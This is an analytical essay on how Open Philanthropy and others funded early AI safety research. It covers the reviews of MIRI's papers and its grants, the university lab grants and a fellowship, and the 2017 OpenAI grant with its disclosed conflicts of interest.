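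This was useful analysis, but it fell well short of tested policies that a government could adopt. Eighteen months was probably too little time to develop those, especially as FHI had to hire in a field with few specialists. FHI's clearest influence on government in 2016 came from Cotton-Barratt's evidence to a British parliamentary committee that recommended a standing commission on AI. His written evidence came from a separate project that FHI shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism, so the FLI center deserves little credit for it.

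The center's next workshop, in February 2017, was about people who might misuse AI. It led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a widely read report that Brundage and 25 others published in 2018. Dafoe and Flynn's research group on the politics of AI grew into the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has been independent of Oxford since 2021.

FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020, and later decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Oxford had given FHI prestige and handled its grants, but it could also shut the institute down while donors were still willing to fund it. CSER, the Cambridge partner, is still open.

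### Weapons, liability and moral judgment

Heather Roff's grant was for research on "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, a phrase diplomats used without agreeing on what it required. Her name doesn't appear on the FLI list either, but in April 2016 she and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, wrote a briefing paper on the subject for a United Nations meeting. They argued that control requires predictable technology, accurate information for the user, time for the user to intervene, and someone accountable for the result. A person who approves targets every few seconds on a computer's advice would not have meaningful control by this standard. The phrase is still common in UN discussions, but governments have not agreed on a binding treaty.

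Peter Asaro studied who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. Its makers may not have been able to predict what it would do, and nobody can sue the system because it isn't a legal person. He promised the Future of Life Institute a book with policy recommendations. The list shows that he published a symposium paper setting out the problem and gave nine talks, several of them on other subjects such as autonomous weapons and the internet of things, but it includes no book. Another grantee, Paula Boddington at Oxford, proposed only "a solid basis" for a code of ethics for AI research, and published a book on the subject in 2017.

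Lawmakers have since dealt with part of Asaro's problem. New European Union rules on product liability, which apply from December 2026, cover software, including AI. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so much still depends on each country's law.

The most ambitious of the three plans came from a group at Duke University that included the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. They wanted to build a system that makes plausible moral judgments and considers rights, promises, family roles and intentions as well as consequences. They planned to use moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning to find out which of these matter, and then to work out how to weigh them when they conflict.

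Their first main paper appeared in a conference track for new ideas. It described two ways to build such a system but did not implement either. The first was to add moral considerations to game theory, and the second was to train a program on people's judgments about many cases. The group also held workshops. At one of them, two of the four speakers on a panel doubted that traditional, rule-based approaches could ever give reliable moral advice.

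In 2018 some of the group applied the second method to kidney exchanges, which match patients with donors. They asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary patients who differed in age, health and drinking habits, estimated how much weight people gave to each difference, and used the weights to break ties between equally good sets of matches. This was a working example of their proposal, though for one narrow decision. The group had also hoped that AI would help people notice bias in their own moral judgments, but a program that learns its weights from a survey will copy any bias the respondents share.

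## Judging an unusual research institute: the grants to MIRI

MIRI's mathematics fell between academic subfields, so ordinary peer review had not settled whether it was any good. In 2016 the institute was spending about $2 million a year and wanted to spend $3–4 million. Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI's research hard to assess, so before deciding on a grant they asked 12 people to read some of it.

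### Five results and 12 reviewers

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months, all from "Agent Foundations", its attempt at a theory of how an ideal AI system should reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy lists the results on its page about the 2016 grant.

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, lets a theorem prover reason about its own proofs. Software that rewrites itself might one day use this to check a new version before installing it.
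- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, is about estimating answers that would take too long to compute.
- *Inductive Coherence* gives unproved mathematical statements probabilities that respect the logical relations between them.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* is about learning to predict results, such as those of long computations, that take longer and longer to arrive.
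- The fifth result was logical induction, MIRI's market-based theory of uncertainty, which it had not yet written up.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Two outsiders read each paper except the paper on reflection, which only one outsider read because few people had the right background. That makes seven outside reviews from eight reviewers, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference. MIRI wanted to keep logical induction confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research program.

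Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, because a large grant would mostly pay for more new staff. It also wanted to avoid papers that Christiano might have worked on with MIRI. Both reasons were sound, but the resulting sample was a poorer guide to the best work MIRI could do.

The outside reviewers judged whether the mathematical argument was sound, whether the result was new, and what it added to the theory of reasoning. They also estimated how long someone else would need to produce comparable results. The advisers judged whether the problem was a real obstacle to safe AI, how far the paper went towards solving it, and how the work compared with other safety research.

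Separating the two judgments helps a funder without technical training, because a paper can be excellent mathematics about a problem that doesn't matter. The question about time was especially useful because anyone can understand the difference between a day's work and a year's, whereas professors mean different things by "interesting".

### What the reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) collects nine of the reviews. The reflection paper received the most favorable reviews. Its outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, and that one of them could build the software in well under a year.

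The paper on delays did worst. One professor thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks but might need a month or two to write a correct proof, and pointed out several gaps in MIRI's own proofs. The other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in "a day or two". Neither reviewer thought the result was important, but their time estimates differed so much that a funder shouldn't put much weight on any single one.

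The reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* found the mathematics sound but were not excited by it. One reviewer did not see why the paper's particular requirements were the right ones for a reasoner with limited computing power, and noted that the running time of MIRI's algorithm grew double-exponentially. The same reviewer had much the same reaction to two or three other MIRI papers, but warned that they had not read those carefully.

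After discussing the papers with its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total reviewed output to that of "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years". The advisers thought a supervised student would have achieved substantially more. The comparison covers only the five results, not everything MIRI did with the $1.65 million it spent in 2015, so it is less damning than it sounds. It also suggests that the newer staff would have benefited from a senior colleague who knew the related research. Several reviewers mentioned relevant work that MIRI had missed.

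The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on would be crucial for making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This was a serious problem for the grant, because the chance of transformative AI arriving that soon was part of Karnofsky's case for prioritizing AI.

The advisers were not certain. One rated the reflection paper about as promising as the proposals they had seen from the FLI competition. Another was pessimistic about *Inductive Coherence* but thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result.

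### Why Open Philanthropy still gave $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, with a strong chance of renewal, and said one could make a case for any annual sum from nothing to $1.5 million.

Its best argument for giving something was that the reviewers might be wrong about the work, which few other funders would support. MIRI had studied these problems for years when almost nobody else did, and Christiano, the adviser who had thought about them longest, tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood the research better than the others, but he had also collaborated with MIRI, which may have made him more sympathetic.

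Open Philanthropy had other reasons for the grant that had little to do with the five results. As early as 2001, MIRI had written in depth about the problem of giving machines the right goals, and the advisers and staff generally agreed that it deserved some money in recognition. MIRI had also helped start two organisations that Open Philanthropy funded. Its senior staff had spent several times as long on the review as a charity normally does, and Open Philanthropy thought it should pay for that time. Open Philanthropy also hoped for better results from MIRI's second research program, on machine learning, announced in May 2016.

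The reviews were the main reason the grant was not larger. Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic writing had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the risks, and that only one of MIRI's researchers, a recent hire, had much practical experience of machine learning. It chose a sum close to what it expected to give to good but not top academic groups, so that the grant would not look like a full endorsement.

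Open Philanthropy still funded MIRI after consulting 12 reviewers, but the review cut the likely grant from $1.5 million a year to $500,000. For a foundation that expects to fund a subject for years, that was worth a few weeks of professors' time.

### MIRI's case for theory first

In its announcement of the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. Its executive director, Soares (2016), replied in detail in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. He argued that nobody knew how a machine should reason about facts it lacked the time to work out, even with a computer the size of Jupiter. He expected any very capable AI system to face this problem. Without a theory of good reasoning, engineers have to build such a system by trial and error, and he doubted that this could make it safe.

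One adviser replied that real systems would use rules of thumb instead of proofs. Soares agreed, but thought that if the ideal method failed, a rough approximation would probably fail too. He compared the missing theory to probability theory, which researchers use to design and analyse ordinary learning programs.

Another adviser preferred practical work, such as the correction researchers had found for Q-learning, a standard method that tends to overestimate how good its options are. The correction improved deep learning systems. Soares didn't object to such work. He expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help, so he wanted MIRI to look for what he called "low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

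He traced most of the dispute to two disagreements. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making a powerful system safe without understanding how it reasons. He was also more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first. The first disagreement is still unresolved, but events have supported the advisers on the second, because MIRI's theory did not divert the field from deep learning.

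### Could the reviewers have judged it?

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave probabilities for each paper.

| Paper | Good | Middling | Bad | What outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive and well written |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
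| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound but not exciting |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Little that was new, with gaps in the proofs |

He correctly expected a lukewarm response overall, but he had given the best-received paper only a 10 percent chance of a good review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect. After the reviews, he admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications.

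Any funder can copy Beckstead's request for a forecast. Once an institute has written its forecast down, it can't claim later that it expected something else. But an accurate forecast of bad reviews doesn't show that the work is good, because an institute doing weak research would make the same forecast if it knew its critics. MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, unless they had time for long discussions with its staff. If that was true, the reviews were weak evidence either way, and Open Philanthropy needed a different test. Beckstead had invited Soares to suggest one, but Soares's published reply doesn't describe one.

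Soares did identify a flaw in the test they used. He regarded *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* as two halves of one result. One method respected logic and the other learned from patterns, and the simple ways of doing each seemed incompatible. MIRI's attempts to combine them led to logical induction. Outside reviewers assessed the papers separately, so they had little chance to see the connection. A funder can avoid this problem by giving a group's related papers to the same reviewer, with a page explaining how they fit together.

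Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, made a more radical argument in an email that Soares published with his reply. He thought useful ideas in AI safety would turn out to be simple, so reviewers who had not struggled with a problem would think they could easily have found the answer. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. By this standard, asking how long a graduate student would need measures the wrong thing. But some ideas are simple because they are trivial, and Yudkowsky's argument gives an outsider no way to recognise them. The best evidence would be other researchers using the ideas to solve their own problems, which usually takes years.

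### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy had planned to wait about two years before reassessing MIRI in depth. Instead, it renewed the grant in October 2017, 14 months after first awarding it, and raised it to $3.75 million over three years. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what the institute could usefully spend. MIRI also had to show that it could raise the other half elsewhere.

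Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for making a large grant to MIRI. It had since made other grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement. It had also received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. It had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research, though most of its technical advisers were still sceptical.

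Earlier that year, Dewey had put the chance that this kind of research would be very helpful at about 10 percent. Suppose an outstanding researcher has a 60 percent chance of writing such an enthusiastic review if the work is valuable, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, one such review should raise a funder's estimate from 10 percent to 25 percent.

That assumes Open Philanthropy asked only one person. If it had asked five and found at least one enthusiast, the probability would rise only to about 14 percent, because five reviewers will often include an enthusiast even when the work is poor. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, publish the review or say how many people it had asked, so outsiders can't tell which calculation is more accurate.

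The review was a good reason to renew the grant, especially as the reviewer had read the result that MIRI thought most important. It was a weaker reason to multiply the annual sum by two and a half. Dewey had thought MIRI was already about the right size to test its approach, and was ambivalent about funding its growth. Open Philanthropy said that one such review would not generally lead it to make a comparable grant to a laboratory. A smaller renewal, followed by two or three more reviews of logical induction, would have been easier to justify.

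### Larger grants for secret research

MIRI changed direction as the new money arrived. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) announced that MIRI was starting to explore new research directions while continuing with Agent Foundations. The new work relied much more on engineering, became MIRI's largest focus, and was mostly secret. Open Philanthropy had increased its support because of logical induction, but MIRI spent much of the following years on other work, which the grant allowed because it was for general support.

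| Award date | Sum | Period | Who set the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Staff, after the review |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Staff |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Committee |

The four grants total about $14.6 million. For the 2019 grant, Open Philanthropy combined the judgments of its committee for effective altruism support, and said it saw the advantages and disadvantages much as before. It did not mention any new technical review in its published explanation. The explanation was only a few paragraphs long, although this grant was five times as large as the $500,000 grant, which Open Philanthropy had explained at great length.

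Announcing the 2020 grant, MIRI (2020) calculated that Open Philanthropy would provide roughly 60 percent of its budget for two years. Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it typically avoided paying more than half of an organisation's costs, so that the organisation would not depend on one funder. About $1.46 million of the grant was to come from Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. MIRI's *April 2020 Newsletter* (2020) later added that Open Philanthropy had dropped the partnership with him and that other funders had covered his share.

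MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said the institute's secret research had made less concrete progress than expected and was being scaled back. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported Soares's judgment that the directions begun in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as the main effort. MIRI had no replacement ready and later turned to policy.

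This failure doesn't prove the 2016 reviewers right, because they had never seen the work that failed. They had doubts about Agent Foundations, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale. Those doubts have held up fairly well, since AI advanced through deep learning and the companies building the leading systems have found little use for MIRI's theory.

MIRI deserves credit for admitting that its largest program had failed. It had enough money to carry on for years without outsiders noticing. General support made it easier to stop. But because the work was secret, donors learned of the failure only when MIRI chose to announce it. In 2016, two people Open Philanthropy trusted had assessed logical induction before MIRI made it public. Open Philanthropy could have made a similar private review each year a condition of the later grants.

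## Funding university laboratories

Open Philanthropy gave four university groups about $10.7 million in 2016 and 2017, roughly $4 million more than FLI had divided among 37 teams. Its staff chose the professors without holding a competition, discussed the research with them, and then left them largely free to decide what to study.

### From a competition to chosen professors

Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI grants, explained the approach in a talk published on the Effective Altruism Forum (Dewey, 2017). He thought the problems Open Philanthropy was interested in were "a little bit unusual" and hard to communicate, so its staff needed to spend time with professors and students to find projects that suited both sides. He called grants made this way "relationship-based grants". A researcher who misreads a call for proposals may write 15 pages on the wrong subject, but a conversation can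 clear up the misunderstanding in minutes.

Dewey also described a chicken-and-egg problem in which students need a professor who will supervise work on AI safety, but professors have little reason to take up the subject without interested students. A four-year grant for a professor and several students provides both together. Professors and students also need workshops where they can meet others who work on the subject. Open Philanthropy held one where it asked grantees and possible grantees to give talks on alignment, and Dewey was pleased with how quickly they connected it to their own fields.

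Large grants also suited a small staff, because one grant of several million dollars takes far less work than dozens of small ones. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* that the main goal for 2016 was to give away more money, and that the team grew little that year.

Applying also became less of a burden on researchers. In the FLI round, researchers wrote about two full proposals for every award. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy paid Percy Liang of Stanford $25,000, about 2 percent of the grant he later received, for the time he spent helping it decide whether to fund his group. No other professor had to write an unsuccessful proposal in competition with his.

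A funder that chooses people directly can only choose those it has heard of. FLI's public competition drew applications from about 300 teams, and outside experts compared the best of them. Other researchers could also see from its senior winners that the subject was respectable, which private conversations could not have shown them. Open Philanthropy itself benefited, since Russell and Liang had both won FLI grants before it funded their groups.

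Dewey reported that finding common ground with AI researchers had been easier than expected, and he took this as a sign that the field was tractable. Professors hoping for a million-dollar grant had a good reason to find common ground with him, which weakens this evidence.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The largest of the four grants went to Berkeley in August 2016 to launch Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It provided $5,555,550 over five years (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Russell's partners included Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, and two professors each at Cornell and Michigan. Possible research topics included how a machine could learn values from text and video as well as behavior, and how it should pursue goals that nobody can fully define, such as "health".

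Open Philanthropy knew of no other mainstream academic of similar seniority who was as focused on the risks of advanced AI. Its staff were also studying how earlier philanthropists had built new fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new academic centers. That impression only weakly supports the grant, because failed efforts may have included new centers just as often.

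The case that Russell's center needed Open Philanthropy's money was stronger. Russell had about $2.1 million from three other funders, but $1.5 million of it was spread over ten years, and he had already committed most of the total or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new money. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but the decision was many months away and competition was stiff, so Open Philanthropy did not wait. The risk of paying for something the government would have funded was modest, because Russell thought the center could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so it could use money from both.

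Open Philanthropy's published account of this grant listed no reservations, unlike its accounts of the Stanford and Montreal grants. The closest it came was to forecast a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the relevant technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant paid about $1.1 million a year, so the center needed almost $900,000 a year from other sources to reach $2 million. Open Philanthropy did not add the outcome to its account, so outsiders can't use the forecast to check its judgment.

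It also did not publish an expected number of students. The center produced research early on, and "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledged support from both Open Philanthropy and the center.

### Liang at Stanford

In May 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded Stanford $1,337,600 over four years for Liang and about three graduate students. Liang planned to spend around 20 percent of his research time on the work. Open Philanthropy asked him to describe the problems he wanted to study, why they mattered and how he might make progress. He proposed to choose among four topics:

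- defending machine learning systems against deliberate attacks
- proving that a system's code does what its designers intended
- building systems that know when they are uncertain
- letting people explain goals to a machine in ordinary language, through dialogue

Open Philanthropy disagreed with Liang about which problems were most promising, and its two reviewers disagreed with each other. It decided not to settle these disagreements in advance. Dewey had once doubted a line of research until Liang persuaded him it was likely to be useful, which was a good reason not to impose a plan. Instead, Dewey's team would check in about every six months, with shorter conversations in between. FLI, by comparison, asked its grantees for one written report a year.

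Open Philanthropy did not name the two reviewers. Readers needed to know whether Jacob Steinhardt was one of them, because he was both a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and Liang's doctoral student.

The work on attacks soon produced results, including the 2018 paper on certified defenses, which acknowledged Open Philanthropy's support. Liang's FLI project had covered unfamiliar conditions and uncertainty, so the new grant partly gave him more time for problems he had already chosen.

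### Bengio in Montreal

FLI had put only about 2 percent of its money into projects mainly about deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million over four years to the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA, now Mila), one of the best university deep learning laboratories. Of this, $1.6 million was for Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal, and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill.

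Open Philanthropy asked the professors how much money they could use productively. Bengio said $400,000 a year, Pineau and Precup estimated $200,000, and Open Philanthropy granted both amounts in full. MILA was already fairly well funded, so the money was unlikely to affect whether the laboratory could hire good students, but it could change what some of them worked on. Many talented researchers passed through Bengio's laboratory before moving to other universities and companies, and Open Philanthropy hoped that some would bring an interest in safety with them.

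Bengio's own interest probably predated the grant. In a 2017 forum discussion, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, a commenter recalled that Bengio had been dismissive three years earlier and credited an FLI conference with changing his mind. Another said that David Krueger, one of Bengio's graduate students, ran safety meetings at the laboratory and had played a significant part. These are forum users' recollections, but they fit Dewey's view that interested students can bring a professor into a field.

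Bengio suggested several projects and was free to drop them all for better ones. Some of Open Philanthropy's advisers had reservations about his plans, and the organization hoped to reach a better understanding with him before deciding on a renewal in 2020. Open Philanthropy would probably not renew the grant if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising.

This condition limits that freedom, because a professor who wants four more years of funding has a reason to move towards the advisers' opinions, even when his own are better. Still, it is a sensible compromise in a new field, since researchers can change course without permission and the funder can eventually stop paying for work it doesn't believe in.

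Open Philanthropy did not list the grant's results. In 2020 Krueger and colleagues published risk extrapolation, a method for training models to cope with distribution shift. The grant was meant to encourage this kind of work, but it may not have funded this research.

### Levine and Dragan at Berkeley

The last of the four awards, in October 2017, supported Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, who both worked on robots that learn. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes two gifts totaling $1,450,016 for a four-year project. Each professor would spend about 20 percent of their time on it, with help from four graduate students.

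The researchers planned to begin with robots whose designers had specified the wrong objective, and to study how this leads to subtle or obvious bad behavior. They could change topic during the grant. Open Philanthropy published only a short description of the grant, which included no reservations or conditions for renewal.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), a paper both professors wrote with their student Siddharth Reddy, dealt with a person who controls a machine badly because she misunderstands how it responds. Their method estimated what she believed about the controls and used this to infer her goal. Evans had studied a similar problem under his FLI grant. The Berkeley paper fits the project's subject, though Open Philanthropy did not list it as a result.

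### What it costs to support a student

Open Philanthropy's own grants allow a rough comparison with the $60,000 a year that many FLI projects had.

| Funding | Per year | Students | Per student per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many three-year FLI projects | about $60,000 | not stated | |
| Liang, Stanford | $334,400 | about 3 | about $111,000 |
| Levine and Dragan, Berkeley | $362,504 | 4 | about $91,000 |
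| Bengio, Pineau and Precup, Montreal | $600,000 | not stated | |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $1,111,110 | not stated | |

The last column is the whole grant divided by the number of students, so it includes any money for the professors' time and other research costs. At these rates, $60,000 pays for between a little over half and two-thirds of a student. Liang's grant, by contrast, was large enough and lasted long enough for his students to spend most of a doctorate on safety.

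At the same rates, the Berkeley center could have supported about 10 to 12 students at a time if it had spent all of Open Philanthropy's money on them. The real number was probably lower, since a new center also needs staff.

FLI's $6.7 million would have paid for about 15 to 18 students for four years on these terms. The same money could fund either a few months of attention from many established researchers or several years of work by far fewer beginners. Funding 37 teams made sense in 2015, when nobody knew which researchers would take to the subject. By 2017 Open Philanthropy had seen some of them at work and could reasonably concentrate its money. But keeping a small open competition alongside the large grants, with awards big enough to fully fund one student, would have been useful for finding professors whom the advisers did not know.

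### A fellowship for doctoral students

A student funded through a professor's grant usually has to work on something the professor wants to study. In his 2017 talk, Dewey said Open Philanthropy hoped to offer a fellowship that autumn to fund students' own work. He expected much of the best research to come from people who had started thinking about AI safety early in their careers and had time to explore many approaches.

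Dewey thought training students was among the best ways to prepare for transformative AI even if it arrived soon. Doctoral students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills. Open Philanthropy saw at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and a student who began a five-year doctorate in 2018 would finish in 2023.

Open Philanthropy named the first seven fellows in May 2018. It chose them for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making AI's long-term effects a central focus of their research. The fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable. Open Philanthropy also planned to bring them together once or twice a year so they would not have to work on an unusual subject alone.

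| Class | Fellows | Applicants | Estimated total | Average per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | more than 180 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 |
| 2019 | 8 | more than 175 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 |
| 2020 | 10 | more than 380 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 |
| 2021 | 4 | 397 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| 2022 | 11 | not stated | $1,840,000 | $167,000 |

These figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018) and its announcements of the 2019 through 2022 classes. The totals cover up to five years and depend on later tuition and exchange rates.

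Open Philanthropy's fellowship was again an open competition, but it funded people instead of projects. Open Philanthropy accepted about 4 percent of applicants in 2018 and 1 percent in 2021, compared with 12 percent in the FLI round. In 2021 nearly 400 people applied for four places, so it probably turned away some students it would have liked to see in the field.

At least three of the first seven fellows already worked on subjects close to AI safety. Aditi Raghunathan, one of Liang's students, studied systems with provable reliability, Felix Berkenkamp studied robots that learn without taking dangerous actions, and Ruth Fong studied what goes on inside deep networks. Others were better known for making AI more capable. Noam Brown, for example, had helped create Libratus, the first program to beat top players at no-limit poker. If such fellows later took up safety research, the field would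 gain outstanding researchers who might never have answered a call for safety projects, but they could also accept the money and carry on as before.

The counterfactual effect is also doubtful because the Open Phil AI Fellowship, which offered a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees, welcomed students who already had funding (Bergal, 2021). For them, the main benefits were independence and the company of other fellows. A student who no longer needs money from a supervisor's grant can choose a topic the grant doesn't cover, but still needs the supervisor's support.

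### Renewals without a published verdict

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Berkeley center in January 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, a figure it updated in April 2024. The yearly funding more than doubled, to about $2.4 million, and was meant to expand the center's research and student training. Open Philanthropy also paid for some of the center's work through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit. One two-year grant of $705,000 to the nonprofit included money for machine learning researchers it hired itself.

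Liang's group received another $1.5 million over three years, about 50% more per year than before. Open Philanthropy repeated its hope that the money would help train younger researchers. The Longterm Wiki, which reproduces grant records, lists a Stanford grant, apparently this one, dated November 2021. It also lists $250,000 for an engineer on Liang's project to test language models for capability, safety and fairness.

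The record for the other two groups is less clear. According to Open Philanthropy's *Mila — AI Safety Research*, Mila later received $2 million over two years for safety research, but Open Philanthropy did not call this a renewal. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025) records that Dragan's laboratory received $775,000 in February 2025, more than seven years after the first gifts.

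Open Philanthropy used the same model for new grants. It gave Berkeley $1,145,000 in 2018 for work by Abbeel and Aviv Tamar with their students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018). In 2019 it gave $1,111,000 for students under Steinhardt, who had become a professor there, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019). A field can grow this way from one supervisor to several in about ten years. But the money stayed within a small group, since Steinhardt had advised the funder and Abbeel and Dragan already belonged to Russell's center.

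The renewals are limited evidence that Open Philanthropy was satisfied, because it had planned from the start to provide long-term support and had said it was optimistic about renewing Liang's grant. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* that staff had completed an internal review of the AI grants, including their impact and the lessons learned, and might publish a summary. The short public explanations of the Berkeley and Stanford renewals contain no such assessment. Open Philanthropy had asked good questions when it funded Liang, including how many students his program brought into the field. Publishing a page of answers in 2021 would have helped other funders decide whether to copy the method.

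## The $30 million grant to OpenAI

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support and a partnership. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee work on safety and governance. Good Ventures gives the same terms in its notice of the grant.

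OpenAI was then a nonprofit just over a year old, and most of its work aimed to make AI more capable. FLI had refused to fund that kind of work in 2015.

### Paying for a partnership

Open Philanthropy (2017) expected that giving OpenAI money would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to the few groups outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. A third company, Vicarious, published too little for Open Philanthropy to judge. Google already owned DeepMind, so OpenAI was the obvious choice for a charity.

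Open Philanthropy thought safety researchers would increasingly need to work inside groups like OpenAI, especially if companies pulled ahead of universities. It also hoped that a leading laboratory's interest would make safety research more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to do it. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for close study of future policy problems, and for high-quality basic research.

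When OpenAI launched, it emphasised distributing AI widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks from AI but might also increase them, for instance if developers needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement with OpenAI, though it expected new ones. It saw their different starting assumptions as a reason to work together.

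Open Philanthropy justified the size of the grant mainly by the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. In that case, it thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than any organisation that only studied the risks. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent. If, to use invented figures, OpenAI then had a 30 percent chance of being decisive, and the board seat then had a 1 percent chance of preventing a disaster, the grant would buy a 0.03 percent chance of preventing one. That is equivalent to paying $100 billion for certainty, which is a good price if the disaster is human extinction. But an equal chance that the grant helps to cause such a disaster would cancel the benefit.

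Open Philanthropy did not discuss that second possibility in the main text of its account, including the danger that $30 million might speed up AI development and leave less time to make it safe. It wrote that it expected continued AI progress to be good for society overall, and that explaining its full thinking on the size of the grant would be "prohibitively difficult". The staff may have weighed the danger privately, but it was the most obvious objection to the grant, and donors who wanted to learn from the decision needed to see Open Philanthropy's answer.

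### About two-thirds of the AI budget

| Recipient | Sum | OpenAI's grant was larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| All 37 projects in the FLI round | $6.7 million | 4.5 |
| Four university groups, 2016–2017 | $10.7 million | 2.8 |
| MIRI, 2016 | $500,000 | 60 |
| MIRI, 2017 | $3.75 million | 8 |

OpenAI's $30 million grant was 65 percent of the approximately $46.3 million that Open Philanthropy awarded in its 2015 contribution to FLI and its main AI grants of 2016 and 2017. The true share was somewhat lower because this total leaves out some grants, including money for FHI, but it would be below half only if the omitted grants exceeded $13.7 million. Open Philanthropy was to pay the OpenAI grant over three years.

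At the per-student cost of Open Philanthropy's grants to Stanford and Berkeley, $10 million a year would have supported roughly 90 to 110 doctoral students. Few professors in 2017 could have supervised them, so spending the whole sum this way was not realistic. Spending part of it on students was more realistic, since a year later Open Philanthropy turned away most applicants for its first fellowships.

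### Housemates and a future brother-in-law

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

These ties affected the evidence for the grant as well as its appearance. Open Philanthropy considered OpenAI and DeepMind the leading candidates, a view it based "in large part" on the opinions of its technical advisers, at least two of whom worked at OpenAI. It also talked to other AI laboratories and to safety organisations, but did not name them. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano had stayed out of the decision. It had published many of the reviews behind MIRI's 2016 grant, but published none with its account of the OpenAI grant, which was 60 times as large.

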